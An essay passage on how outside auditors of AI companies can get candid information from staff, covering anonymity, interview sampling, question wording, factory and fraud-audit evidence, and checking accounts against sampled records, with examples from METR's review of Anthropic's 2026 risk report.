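Removing names from a survey protects anonymity less than people expect, because a few ordinary facts can identify someone. If a company of 2,000 people has 50 teams, three offices and four bands for length of service, a survey that asks for all three facts has 600 possible combinations of answers, with about three people in each on average.

An auditor can refuse to publish results for small groups, as the Baker Panel did at BP, or ask for fewer facts in the first place. But asking for fewer facts limits what the auditor can learn. Without team names, Boudreau and colleagues could not have discovered that harassment was spread across most teams rather than committed by a few supervisors.

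Free-text answers are even riskier. A manager who has read someone's messages for years may recognise their phrasing. The auditor wants details from restricted documents, but each one narrows the source to the people who opened the document, and the security team probably has a list of them.

One solution is for the auditor to give each reader only as much detail as they need. An engineer might tell the auditor that the test for biological risks ran on a particular checkpoint on 3 May because the newer one kept crashing. Perhaps three people know all of that. If the auditor tells the company only that "a dangerous-capability test for a recent release used an outdated version of the model", perhaps sixty people could have said it. The auditor needs the engineer's help to estimate these numbers, and can get it quickly by asking "Who else knows this?" and "Which part would give you away?" before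 the interview ends.

### Does anonymity suggest danger?

The management researchers Detert and Burris (2016) argue in *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?* that offering anonymity can backfire because it implies that speaking openly is unsafe. They add that it can set off a hunt for whoever made a remark, and that companies struggle to fix a problem without the specifics that anonymous people leave out.

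Some experimental evidence supports the first point. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) found that an elaborate assurance of confidentiality could make people less willing to take part in a survey, apparently because it led them to expect threatening questions. An auditor who opens an interview about release schedules by talking for five minutes about encryption and retaliation could alarm someone who had been relaxed.

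But this argument is much stronger at a company where people feel safe. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs, as at OpenAI in October 2026, already have reason to think that speaking frankly might be dangerous. In Bangladesh, all the workers who heard the explanation of hard garbling finished the survey, and they reported more. An auditor can also reduce the problem by offering everyone the same choice of a named interview, a confidential one or an anonymous form, and by briefly describing the choice as routine.

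Losing the chance to ask follow-up questions is more serious, but technology partly solves this. SecureDrop, a system that many news organisations use to receive documents, gives each source a random codename. The source can log in with it later to read and answer the journalist's questions, without giving a name or an email address. An auditor could use a similar two-way channel to ask an anonymous engineer which log to request, or whether the problem also affected the next release.

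Such a channel protects an engineer only if they use it carefully. Logging in from a company laptop could leave a trace, and each answer makes it easier to work out who is writing. The engineer may also not come back to continue the conversation, because they forget or decide it is too risky. The first form should therefore ask for what the auditor needs most, which is usually where to find a record that would confirm the problem.

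## Who should be interviewed, and how should they be asked?

Protecting staff who speak up only helps if the auditor reaches someone who knows about the problem. An auditor with time for fifteen interviews at a company of thousands will miss most of the people who know about any particular fault. If the auditor does meet one of them, a vague question can easily waste the interview.

### Finding people to interview

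The easiest way to find interviewees is to ask the company for names, because managers know who ran which test and an outsider could spend days working it out. But managers may also know who is unhappy, and could leave those people out. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, cites evidence that factory managers steered auditors away from the most vulnerable or aggrieved workers. Nominations can also mislead unintentionally. If an auditor asks for someone who can explain the safety tests, a manager will probably suggest a confident speaker who thinks well of the tests.

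An open call for volunteers, like the one METR used at Anthropic, prevents managers from choosing who is interviewed. It tends to attract people who are comfortable with the company, along with a few who are angry enough to come forward anyway. Busy people with moderate worries will probably ignore it.

Choosing interviewees at random from the full staff list avoids both problems. It also gives them some protection, because a manager who sees an engineer go into the interview room can assume the engineer was picked by chance. However, most people in a random sample will know nothing about any given problem, some will decline, and the list may omit contractors. The auditor should at least report how many people declined, since they may have the most to say.

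The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, assesses the safety culture of plants with performance problems. Under its April 2025 guidance, assessors get complete organisation charts with names and contact details, and choose focus-group members at random within each department. They also tell all staff how to reach them, and add interviews when new issues come up. Under older NRC guidance, assessors check that the people who turn up are the ones they selected, and question any substitutes. An auditor of an AI company should do the same, because the sample is no longer random if the company can replace people in it.

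Referrals can help an auditor find people they wouldn't have picked from an organisation chart. The auditor can ask each interviewee who else worked on a test and who disagreed with the result. But people tend to name colleagues they know and like, so ten referrals may all lead to the same circle of friends. As with requests for logs, following up a referral immediately could reveal who made it, so it is safer to contact the person along with several others.

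Former employees no longer have to fear a manager at the company, although shares or an exit agreement may still give it some hold over them. They can also compare the company with their current workplace. Human Rights Watch similarly drew on the experience of 20 insiders, all current or former auditors, when it studied factory audits.

Former staff are more likely than current staff to have a grievance, and some now work for a rival. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because someone who left a year ago may have missed about three major releases. It isn't clear how much less accurate they are than current staff, but an auditor can use what they say without knowing this. If a bitter former engineer names a specific test, month and log, the auditor can check the claim. Relying on the same engineer's opinion of the company's current culture would be riskier.

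### The chance of hearing about a problem

Suppose that 5 of a company's 200 technical staff know about a faulty safety test, and the auditor interviews 15 of the 200 at random (all the numbers here are illustrative). The chance that all five are among the 185 people the auditor doesn't interview is

(185/200) × (184/199) × (183/198) × (182/197) × (181/196) ≈ 0.67.

The auditor therefore has about a 33% chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. If each such person has a 30% chance of disclosing the problem, independently of the others, the auditor has about an 11% chance of hearing about it. The table shows how this changes with the design of the audit.

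| Whom the auditor interviews | Chance that a person who knows would disclose | Chance of interviewing someone who knows | Chance of hearing about the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 at random | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| 30 at random | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| 15 at random | 60% | 33% | 21% |
| 15 at random from a group of 40 that includes four of the five | 30% | 86% | 38% |
| The same, from the group of 40 | 60% | 86% | 65% |
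| All 200 | 30% | 100% | 83% |

Doubling the number of interviews helps about as much as doubling frankness. If s is the share of staff interviewed, d the chance that a person who knows would disclose, and k the number who know, then

chance of hearing ≈ 1 − (1 − s × d)^k,

so s and d matter only through their product. Fifteen more interviews could take an auditor another week, whereas a better question takes no extra time.

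Targeting helps most in this example, but only if the auditor picks the right group. If the group of 40 includes only one of the five, the chance of hearing about the problem falls back to 11%, and if it includes none, the chance is zero. The auditor could hedge by interviewing ten people from the group and five from the rest of the company. This lowers the chance from 38% to 28% if four of the five are in the group, but leaves about a 5% chance if none are. An anonymous survey of the whole company could help the auditor choose the group.

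Some evidence from supply chains also favours targeting. Benstead et al. (2020) suggest that auditors are more likely to find the key signs of modern slavery if they target the whole recruitment process, interview managers and workers in parallel, and review documents. Their evidence is a first-hand account, not an experiment.

If the five people share a reason to keep quiet, the 83% in the last row of the table is too high, and the true figure could be as low as 30%. A shared reason hardly matters with 15 random interviews, because the auditor will rarely meet more than one of the five.

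### Questions that presume a problem

An auditor could ask an engineer "How did testing go?", "All the tests ran on the final version, didn't they?" or "Which tests ran on an older version?" *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared these three types of question in four experiments. The table shows how many people disclosed the problem.

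| Who answered, and what they could disclose | General question | Question presuming no problem | Question presuming a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people online, about their own conduct at work, such as false sick days | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| 101 people playing hiring managers, about complaints from staff | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| 219 people selling an iPod that had crashed twice | 8% | 61% | 89% |
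| People online, about personal email or social media in work time | 1% | 7% | 30% |
| People online, about gaming in work time | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The last two rows come from one experiment with 500 people, and the same group answered the general question for both.

The hiring experiment is the closest to an audit interview. Participants met face to face with a job candidate who secretly worked for the researchers. They could expect an extra dollar if the candidate took the job. They had read that junior staff had sued the firm over its culture and that complaints had stayed high since. Every candidate mentioned that the firm had had some trouble in the past. When the candidate asked what the culture was like now, most participants left out the complaints, and many talked about things like free coffee and casual Fridays. When the candidate asked how many major complaints there had been since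 the lawsuit, every participant acknowledged them.

Participants rated their own honesty about the same whichever question they were asked. Someone who answers a general question with pleasant facts may feel they have answered it properly, so an honest engineer who is asked "How did testing go?" could leave out a broken test without feeling evasive.

In the iPod experiment, sellers thought that buyers who asked what problems the iPod had were more knowledgeable and assertive, and these impressions explained part of the difference in honesty. VanEpps and Hart also argue in a later review, *Questions and deception* (2022), that a question signals what the asker knows and expects to hear. The first piece of advice in Harvard Business Review's *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers* (2025) is to prepare before the conversation, which for an auditor means reading the test reports.

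Minson and colleagues didn't test a specific question that presumes nothing, such as "Did any tests run on an older version?" Some of the benefit seems to come from naming the problem, because even questions that presumed its absence did much better than general ones in the first three experiments. A neutral specific question might get much of the benefit with less pressure, but this is a guess. The people in the experiments also had roughly equal status and very little at stake, such as a dollar for a student. An engineer who has a mortgage and unvested shares may react differently.

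Direct questions can also prompt lies. Minson and colleagues cite earlier scenario studies by Schweitzer and Croson, in which people who imagined a direct question were less likely to leave out the truth than people who imagined no question, but more likely to lie. An auditor may still prefer a lie to an omission, because the auditor can later check a lie against logs, while an omission leaves nothing to check. Another study they cite found that people were more likely to admit they hadn't voted if they thought someone would verify their answers. An auditor who plans to compare answers with test records should probably say so at the start.

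### False concerns

Presuming a problem that doesn't exist can annoy honest people. In the fourth experiment, participants rated the interviewer's warmth and competence lowest after a question that presumed they played games at work, which few people do. An auditor who asks a careful engineer how many results they have hidden could lose that engineer's help for the rest of the audit.

A leading question can also create a false memory. In a 1975 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, people watched a film of a car, and some were then asked how fast it was going when it passed the barn, though the film showed no barn. A week later, these people were significantly more likely to remember seeing a barn than people whose question hadn't mentioned one. An engineer who is asked "What went wrong with the biology test?" might likewise start to remember an ordinary delay as a warning sign. They might also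 assume that the auditor has seen something and go along with it. Minson and colleagues suggest that this kind of inference could explain another of Loftus's results, in which people estimated higher speeds when the question said that the cars had "smashed" instead of "bumped".

The question about playing games at work produced hardly any more admissions when it presumed guilt, which is mildly reassuring. But people know whether they have done that. Staff are often much less sure whether an odd test result meant anything, so leading questions about such results would probably sway them more.

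An auditor can limit this risk by starting with an open request for the whole story, then asking neutral, specific questions, and presuming a problem only if there is already evidence of one. If an engineer mentions a concern, the auditor should ask how they know and what record would show it. The auditor should record the question as well as the answer, because a concern raised unprompted is stronger evidence than one that follows a leading question.

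### Open questions and other people's worries

General questions did badly in these experiments because the researchers already knew which problem they were looking for. An auditor often doesn't know, and an open question may be the only way to learn about a problem they wouldn't have thought to ask about. "Take me through the last release, from the first test to the final approval" is likely to work better than "Do you have any concerns?", because the engineer can describe a skipped step without calling it a problem.

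Interviewers also need some freedom to adapt their questions. *Sample Questions for Safety Culture Components*, part of the NRC's inspection guidance, tells interviewers to reword questions for their audience instead of reading them out. But a small change can turn "Which tests ran late?" into "None of the tests ran late, did they?", and Minson and colleagues' results suggest that the two will get very different answers. An auditor could let interviewers change a question's vocabulary but not what it assumes.

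People may say more about their colleagues than about themselves. In a pilot survey by Minson and colleagues, 25% of 101 people said they knew someone who played games in work time. In the main experiment, no more than 2% admitted doing so. The figures don't prove that people lied, because many people can know the same gamer. But this overlap helps an auditor who needs to find a problem, not count the people who caused it. If each of the five people who know about the faulty test has told three different colleagues, 20 people know something about it. Fifteen random interviews then have an 81% chance of reaching at least one of them, up from 33% when only the original five knew. If each person who knows has a 30% chance of mentioning it when interviewed, the auditor's chance of hearing about it rises from 11% to 37%.

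"What do people on your team worry about?" is easier to answer than "Who skipped the test?" because staff don't have to accuse a friend. Questions about unwritten rules have the same advantage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* describes focus groups in which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff discussed the process for formally disagreeing with a document. One participant said that "the unwritten policy … is you will not — not concur", and many others also believed they were expected to agree.

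Staff who are asked about others may repeat hearsay. If one engineer misreads a log and tells everyone at lunch, an auditor could hear the same false story from six people who seem to be independent witnesses. The auditor should ask each of them whether they saw the log themselves.

### Several accounts of one event

If several people were at a meeting where a company decided to release a model, the auditor should interview them separately first. This gives each of them some privacy and stops the most senior person from shaping what the others say. It also makes agreement between their accounts more informative, as long as they haven't compared notes beforehand.

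Joint interviews do less harm than one might expect. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, pairs of witnesses remembered less when interviewed together. But these pairs also had individual interviews before and after the joint one, and over all the interviews they gave about 60 correct details, compared with 62 for pairs interviewed only individually, a difference that was not statistically significant. Witnesses can also pick up each other's mistakes, but *Writing Alone or Together*, a study of police officers' reports, notes that in the few experiments where witnesses recalled an event together, they corrected each other's errors more often than they adopted them. Once an auditor has the separate accounts, a joint meeting could therefore be a good way to clear up a technical disagreement, provided that nobody's confidential remarks come up.

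Even a witness who wants to help will leave things out. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, showed 80 people a two-minute film of a man stalking a woman, then interviewed each of them twice. They used the cognitive interview, a method that police use with cooperative witnesses. The interviewer builds rapport, asks the witness to picture the scene, and lets them describe everything they remember without interruption before asking specific questions. The interviewer also tells them not to guess and that "I don't know" is a fine answer.

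In the first interview, people gave an average of 63 correct details and 12 wrong ones. New details in the second interview raised the totals to 78 and 18, which lowered overall accuracy from 84% to 81%. Only about seven in ten of the new details were correct, so they are better used as leads than as findings. Having the same person conduct both interviews made no difference to the number of correct details. People first interviewed a week after the film gave about 50 correct details in that interview, compared with roughly 70 for those interviewed straight away.

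An auditor asking about a release from eight months ago should expect larger gaps and shouldn't assume that an engineer who adds something at a second meeting hid it at the first. Odinot and colleagues note that lawyers and judges often treat changes in a witness's story as a sign of unreliability, although research has found only a weak link between consistency and accuracy.

### The room and the record

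Managers should not sit in on their staff's interviews. Under the older NRC guidance, assessors should ask any managers who turn up at a focus group of ordinary staff to leave, and offer them a private meeting instead. Having a company lawyer in the room poses a similar problem, even if only to protect trade secrets. The lawyer could instead explain to all staff in advance the limits on what they can disclose, and be available by phone if an interviewee wants advice.

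Recording an interview preserves exactly what the engineer said, which is useful when a finding depends on whether a test "failed" or "never finished". But it also captures the engineer's voice, and some people will choose their words more carefully when they see a microphone. There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect in audits. For sensitive interviews, two auditors could take notes instead, compare them the same day, and read back to the engineer any technical sentence they plan to rely on.

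Where interviews take place also matters. Transparentem's investigators always interview workers away from the workplace and without their employer's knowledge, usually one-to-one. The NRC focus groups show why such precautions can be important. Participants described employees meeting with a manager about their immediate supervisor, and in every case they shared, the supervisor found out and promptly confronted the employee.

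Staff at an AI company can't safely copy Transparentem's method without the company's permission, because meeting an outsider could break its rules. Before the audit starts, the company could give all staff written permission to meet the auditor without telling anyone. The auditor would then arrange meetings through personal phones or email accounts to keep them off shared work calendars.

### What factory audits reveal about auditors

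The best large-scale evidence on how auditors affect results comes from factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. The study counted violations of labour standards, such as excessive working hours or blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The firm said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent its best teams to the worst factories.

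Teams with more training recorded more violations, about one more for every seven extra courses that their best-trained member had taken. Graduate degrees had no clear effect. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each additional year added less. The courses covered subjects such as labour law and how to spot a manipulated payroll. The equivalent for an AI auditor might be learning how a test can give a misleading result, which would also help them ask the specific questions that worked in Minson and colleagues' experiments.

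All-female teams recorded 0.35 more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams nearly 0.5 more. Factory auditors told the researchers that workers, who were mostly women, spoke more openly to female auditors, and one interviewee said male managers might find it hard to open up to women. If this explains the result, a varied team may suit an AI company too, since different staff will find different people easy to talk to. But female auditors may instead have inspected more thoroughly or been stricter about recording what they found.

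Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded about 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. They controlled for later audits generally finding less, so the drop isn't simply because factories had fixed their problems. Returning auditors may look for what they found last time, or may have become too friendly with the managers, and the researchers recommend rotating auditors. This is compatible with Odinot and colleagues' finding that a second interview brings out new details, because those witnesses had no relationship with their interviewers to protect. An embedded evaluator could stay for the whole audit to keep the benefits of familiarity, while a newcomer repeats some of the interviews. The NRC similarly has at least two assessors independently collect information from each group of staff.

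Short and colleagues measured whole audits, which combine interviews with inspections and document checks, so their results can't show how much interviews contributed to any of these differences. Suppose auditors learn of one violation in five from workers, or 1.3 of the average 6.5. Women would then be learning of about a quarter more violations from interviews than men if the whole gap of 0.35 between all-female and all-male teams came from interviews, but no more than men if it came from inspecting fire exits. A higher count also isn't necessarily more accurate, since a strict auditor may record trivial faults that a sensible one would ignore.

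Auditors who press harder may find more but get less cooperation afterwards. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved their working conditions more when auditors were highly trained and the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, and especially when both were true. An auditor can combine the two by asking precise, well-informed questions in a friendly way.

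## Can documents and records recover what interviews miss?

Even a skilled interviewer learns only what staff know, remember and are willing to say. Records can fill some of the gaps, because a test log exists whether or not the engineer who ran the test is willing to discuss it. At the Texas City refinery, computers recorded that a tower was being overfilled, which operators did not report. This happened in more than three-quarters of start-ups, so an auditor who read the records of three random start-ups would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one case.

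### Checking an account against records

Triangulation means checking one source of evidence against others that could contradict it. Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that the team ran the last biology test on the version of the model it released. The auditor can check this as follows:

1. Write the claim down precisely, including the test, the model version and the date.
2. List the records that should exist if the claim is true. A test run normally leaves a log that names the checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a charge for computing time, a file of results, and a message telling colleagues the score.
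3. Get those records without letting the company choose them, ideally by searching its systems directly.
4. Compare the dates, versions and scores with the claim and with each other.
5. Take any mismatch back to the staff involved and ask them to explain it.

Many mismatches will have mundane explanations, such as a renamed checkpoint or a clock set to another time zone, but following up on them can uncover errors. In 2025, for example, METR's request for details led Anthropic to correct a checklist answer.

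The records also have to be independent of each other. A release document, a slide for the board and a blog post may all give the same score because someone copied it from one spreadsheet, so their agreement proves very little. The charge for computing time is a better check because it comes from a billing system that the safety team probably can't edit.

A record can also make it safer for the engineer to speak. If the auditor already has a log showing that the test used an older checkpoint, the engineer only has to explain it, and the company can see that the auditor learned of the problem from the log. This may also help someone who is reluctant to get a friend into trouble, because the friend's mistake is already known. The auditor should still ask for the engineer's own account before producing the log, because otherwise the engineer could fit the account to the log, even without meaning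 to.

This protection fails if the company can work out that a conversation led the auditor to the log. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies track which files an outside reviewer reads, to protect their secrets. That record could show that the auditor opened one obscure log an hour after meeting one engineer. Auditors could ask the company to keep the record from the managers they are auditing, and could also open many other logs.

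### What an AI company's records can show

Homewood and colleagues describe four tiers of evidence for checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. Structural information covers how the company intends to govern itself, and procedural information covers how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information covers daily work and includes staff interviews. Technical information comes from the models and the systems that run them. Gomez and colleagues later used the same tiers for internal audit.

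The table applies the tiers to five kinds of record. The last two columns are judgements about what an auditor could learn.

| Record | Tier | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident tickets | Procedural | When someone reported a failure, who handled it and when they closed it | Failures that nobody reported |
| Evaluation logs | Technical | Which model version a test used, its score, and any runs that crashed | Whether the test measured the right thing |
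| Launch approvals | Procedural | Who approved a release, when, and on what conditions | Whether they had read the results, or who objected aloud |
| Drafts of safety reports | Procedural | Warnings that someone softened or removed | Whether the change hid a problem or corrected a mistake |
| Internal messages | Operational | What people thought at the time | Conversations in person or on private phones |

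Internal messages are probably the closest substitute for a frank interview, because people wrote them before they knew an auditor would ask. But they are easy to misread. An engineer who writes "lol we're all going to die" after a bad test result may be joking, so the auditor should ask the engineer what the message meant before treating it as a safety concern.

Homewood and colleagues rank sources by confidentiality, with staff interviews in the middle and operational messages, system logs and evaluation results at the top. Interviews may therefore be easier for an auditor to get than the records needed to check them. Of the three packages of sources they suggest, the smallest includes only structural information, the middle one adds procedural information and staff interviews, and only the most comprehensive covers all four tiers of confidentiality. Under the middle package, an engineer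 could tell the auditor that a test had used an old checkpoint, but the auditor might have no right to see the evaluation results.

### Trading one kind of access for another

If a company refuses one kind of access, an auditor might accept more of another instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when this trade works, though for audits of AI models rather than paperwork. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access to a model's inner workings, the number of queries it could send to the model, and its computing power.

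How much deeper access helped the auditor depended on the task. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's question. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive for catching this. To detect lies by large language models, the auditor needed some access to their internal calculations, but deeper access added little.

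The second task is the most relevant to documents. An auditor who trusts a company's records but has too few of them can reasonably ask for more. An auditor who suspects that the company swapped or edited them needs access to the system that produced them, because more edited copies would not help. This is only an analogy. Goyal and colleagues say their method could cover documentation and logs, but they did not test either. The models in the second task were also small classifiers, not frontier systems.

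### How many records to read

In document sampling, the auditor often picks the records at random. If a fault affects a share p of the records, each record the auditor draws has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that all n records in the sample are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the sample that has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty record:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

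If p is 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 records.

| Share of records with the fault | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. An auditor needs about 59 records whether the company has 5,000 test logs or 500,000, so checking for common faults by sampling takes little work. An auditor can read all of a small collection, such as the three launch approvals a year from a company with three major releases a year.

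To use the formula, the auditor must decide what counts as a fault. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a company's promises into controls, meaning specific policies, processes or technical measures that someone can check. One of their examples is a meeting after each release to review the safety case, the company's argument that the model is safe enough. The reviewer would then test a random set of controls for each of the company's safety objectives.

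The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of them, the number needed for a 5% fault rises from 59 to 119. Someone who has never run a dangerous-capability test might read a log and not notice that the model refused most of the questions, which makes its low score a poor measure of its knowledge.

A clean sample can also miss many faulty logs. If the auditor reads 59 of 10,000 logs and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than 5% of the logs are faulty, but that could still be almost 500.

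### Rare faults and missing records

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a single rare event. If one log in 10,000 records a disastrous test, a random sample of 59 logs has about a 0.6% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 9,500 logs. Many of the problems an AI auditor cares about are rare, single events, such as one skipped test before one release.

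A tip makes an auditor much more likely to find a problem in the records. If an engineer says that something went wrong with the biology tests in May, and there were 20 of those, the auditor can read all 20. Even a vague hint from an interview could therefore be more useful than thousands of randomly chosen records.

An auditor who samples existing records can find every one of them in order and still miss a test that a team skipped, because the skipped test left no log. The auditor should instead start from a list of the records that ought to exist, such as a log of every test that the company's safety framework requires for each release, and look for each one.

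A missing record is stronger evidence that something didn't happen when people reliably record such things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a team skipped a test. Tests that take place leave a log 98% of the time, and skipped tests have one only 1% of the time. If the auditor finds no log, the chance of a skipped test rises to about 93%. Suppose the auditor also thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody objected at the launch meeting, and that minute-takers record such objections only 30% of the time. If the minutes include no objection, the chance that there was one falls only to about 15%, so the auditor would have to ask the people who were there.

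Auditors can also sample from the wrong set of records. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that these filters had not covered some conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web gives the number of affected conversations in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

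If nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap, interviews could not have revealed it. But a single contractor conversation might have revealed it, if the record showed whether the filters had run. A random sample from all of Claude's traffic could easily have included no contractor conversations. If they made up 0.1% of that traffic (an invented figure), a sample of 59 conversations would have had about a 6% chance of including one. Auditors should therefore sample separately from each route by which people reach a model, including routes that only staff and contractors use.

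### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

The clearest AI example of what documents can reveal comes from the same August report. Anthropic wrote public and private versions of the report. METR received the private one, along with what it called "extensive other non-public data", during its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was going. METR could therefore compare what the company told the public with the estimates behind it.

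The public version described Anthropic's research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using the private report's figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

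The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. A reader of the public version could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was confident it was below a doubling.

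Anthropic should not have been very confident that the true value was below two. If its estimate of 1.97 had a typical error of 0.2 in either direction (an invented figure), there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance but not make it negligible.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it is fairer to call it incomplete than false. METR also agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an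 amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR did not need anyone at Anthropic to report the difference in wording, and most of the staff it interviewed may not have known about it.

The documents left some questions unanswered. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. METR also relied on staff to explain what the internal measurements meant. It used records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

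A lighter review of another part of the August report drew on much less material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only that version can judge whether the company's argument makes sense and its conclusions follow, but can't tell whether someone miscopied a number from the underlying data or left out an awkward result.

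### How fraud comes to light

Fraud investigators have far more data than AI auditors on whether people or documents reveal hidden problems. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly collects cases from its members. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for.

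Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026). Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also exposed 43% of the frauds, more than three times the 14% exposed by internal audit, the next most common method.

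Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a smaller role for employees in their 2010 study of major frauds at large US companies. No single group exposed as many as a fifth of the frauds. Employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, 7%.

The studies cover different kinds of fraud, which may explain much of the gap. Most of ACFE's cases involve someone stealing from or cheating their employer, so the employer is glad to hear about it. In the frauds Dyck and colleagues studied, the company itself was often misleading investors, so an employee who spoke up could be accusing their own bosses. An AI company that hides a failed safety test is more like the companies in Dyck's study.

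Neither study shows that tips work better than audits. Thousands of employees see a company's work every day, while an auditor may visit once a year, so employees would expose more frauds even if each of them were much less likely than an auditor to notice one. Both studies also leave out frauds that nobody discovered. And a tip usually only starts an investigation, after which someone has to find the invoices that prove the fraud.

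Still, the figures are a strong argument against relying on documents alone. Financial records are unusually good evidence, because the law requires companies to keep them and every payment should also appear in someone else's accounts. Yet a large share of frauds emerged only when a person said something. AI companies' safety records aren't covered by such long-established rules, and usually no second party keeps a matching copy, so an auditor who relies on documents alone will probably miss more than a financial auditor would by doing the same.

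### Records the company chooses to show

An auditor can sample fairly only from the records a company makes available. If the company removes 50 bad logs and puts the remaining 1,000 in a folder, the auditor could read all 1,000 and find nothing. The formula would give a reassuring result, but it wouldn't cover the logs the company removed.

Goyal and colleagues report that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had to work at OpenAI's offices and keep to seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand. The researchers also could not query the main model involved in the breach. An auditor who can't follow an unexpected lead loses much of the benefit of checking interviews against records, since the most useful record is often one that nobody thought to request at the start.

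METR had much broader access at Anthropic a few months later, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Companies have legitimate reasons to decline. Homewood and colleagues warn that logs and ticketing systems can expose personal data and trade secrets. They suggest masking sensitive details or having the reviewer read documents on the company's premises, both of which are better than withholding a record.

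Auditors can look for signs of missing records. Incident tickets usually have consecutive numbers, so a jump from 4,112 to 4,119 is worth asking about. If the billing system shows that a team paid for 340 test runs and the folder holds 290 logs, the auditor can ask for the other 50. The auditor can also list every request the company refuses and publish the total, which reveals no company secrets.

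In the United States, attorney-client privilege also lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Showing them to an outsider can forfeit the protection, so even an honest company may refuse. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a test log doesn't become privileged because someone attached it to an email to a lawyer. An auditor could ask for a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects, as parties to US lawsuits commonly do.

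Homewood and colleagues consider law firms as possible reviewers partly because legal privilege can protect what they hear and find. This might make executives more willing to speak frankly, but it would also make it easier for the company to keep a bad result private.

### When staff stop writing things down

Once staff know that an auditor may read their messages, they may write fewer of them. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff could censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. Companies have a reason to encourage this, because a document showing that managers knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue the company for negligence.

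Records may be missing even when a company has a legal duty to keep them. In 2023, in an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats as required. Google had let each employee decide whether to save chats, many of which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. It is unknown how often staff at AI companies avoid writing things down because of safety audits.

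A company can look safer than it is if staff write down fewer of their objections after an audit. Suppose staff object to 100 decisions a year and put 40 of the objections in writing. After the first audit, they object just as often but write down only 10. At the second audit, the company can present the three-quarters drop in written objections as progress. The auditor has less evidence, and so do the company's engineers, who may need to know next year why someone worried about a particular test.

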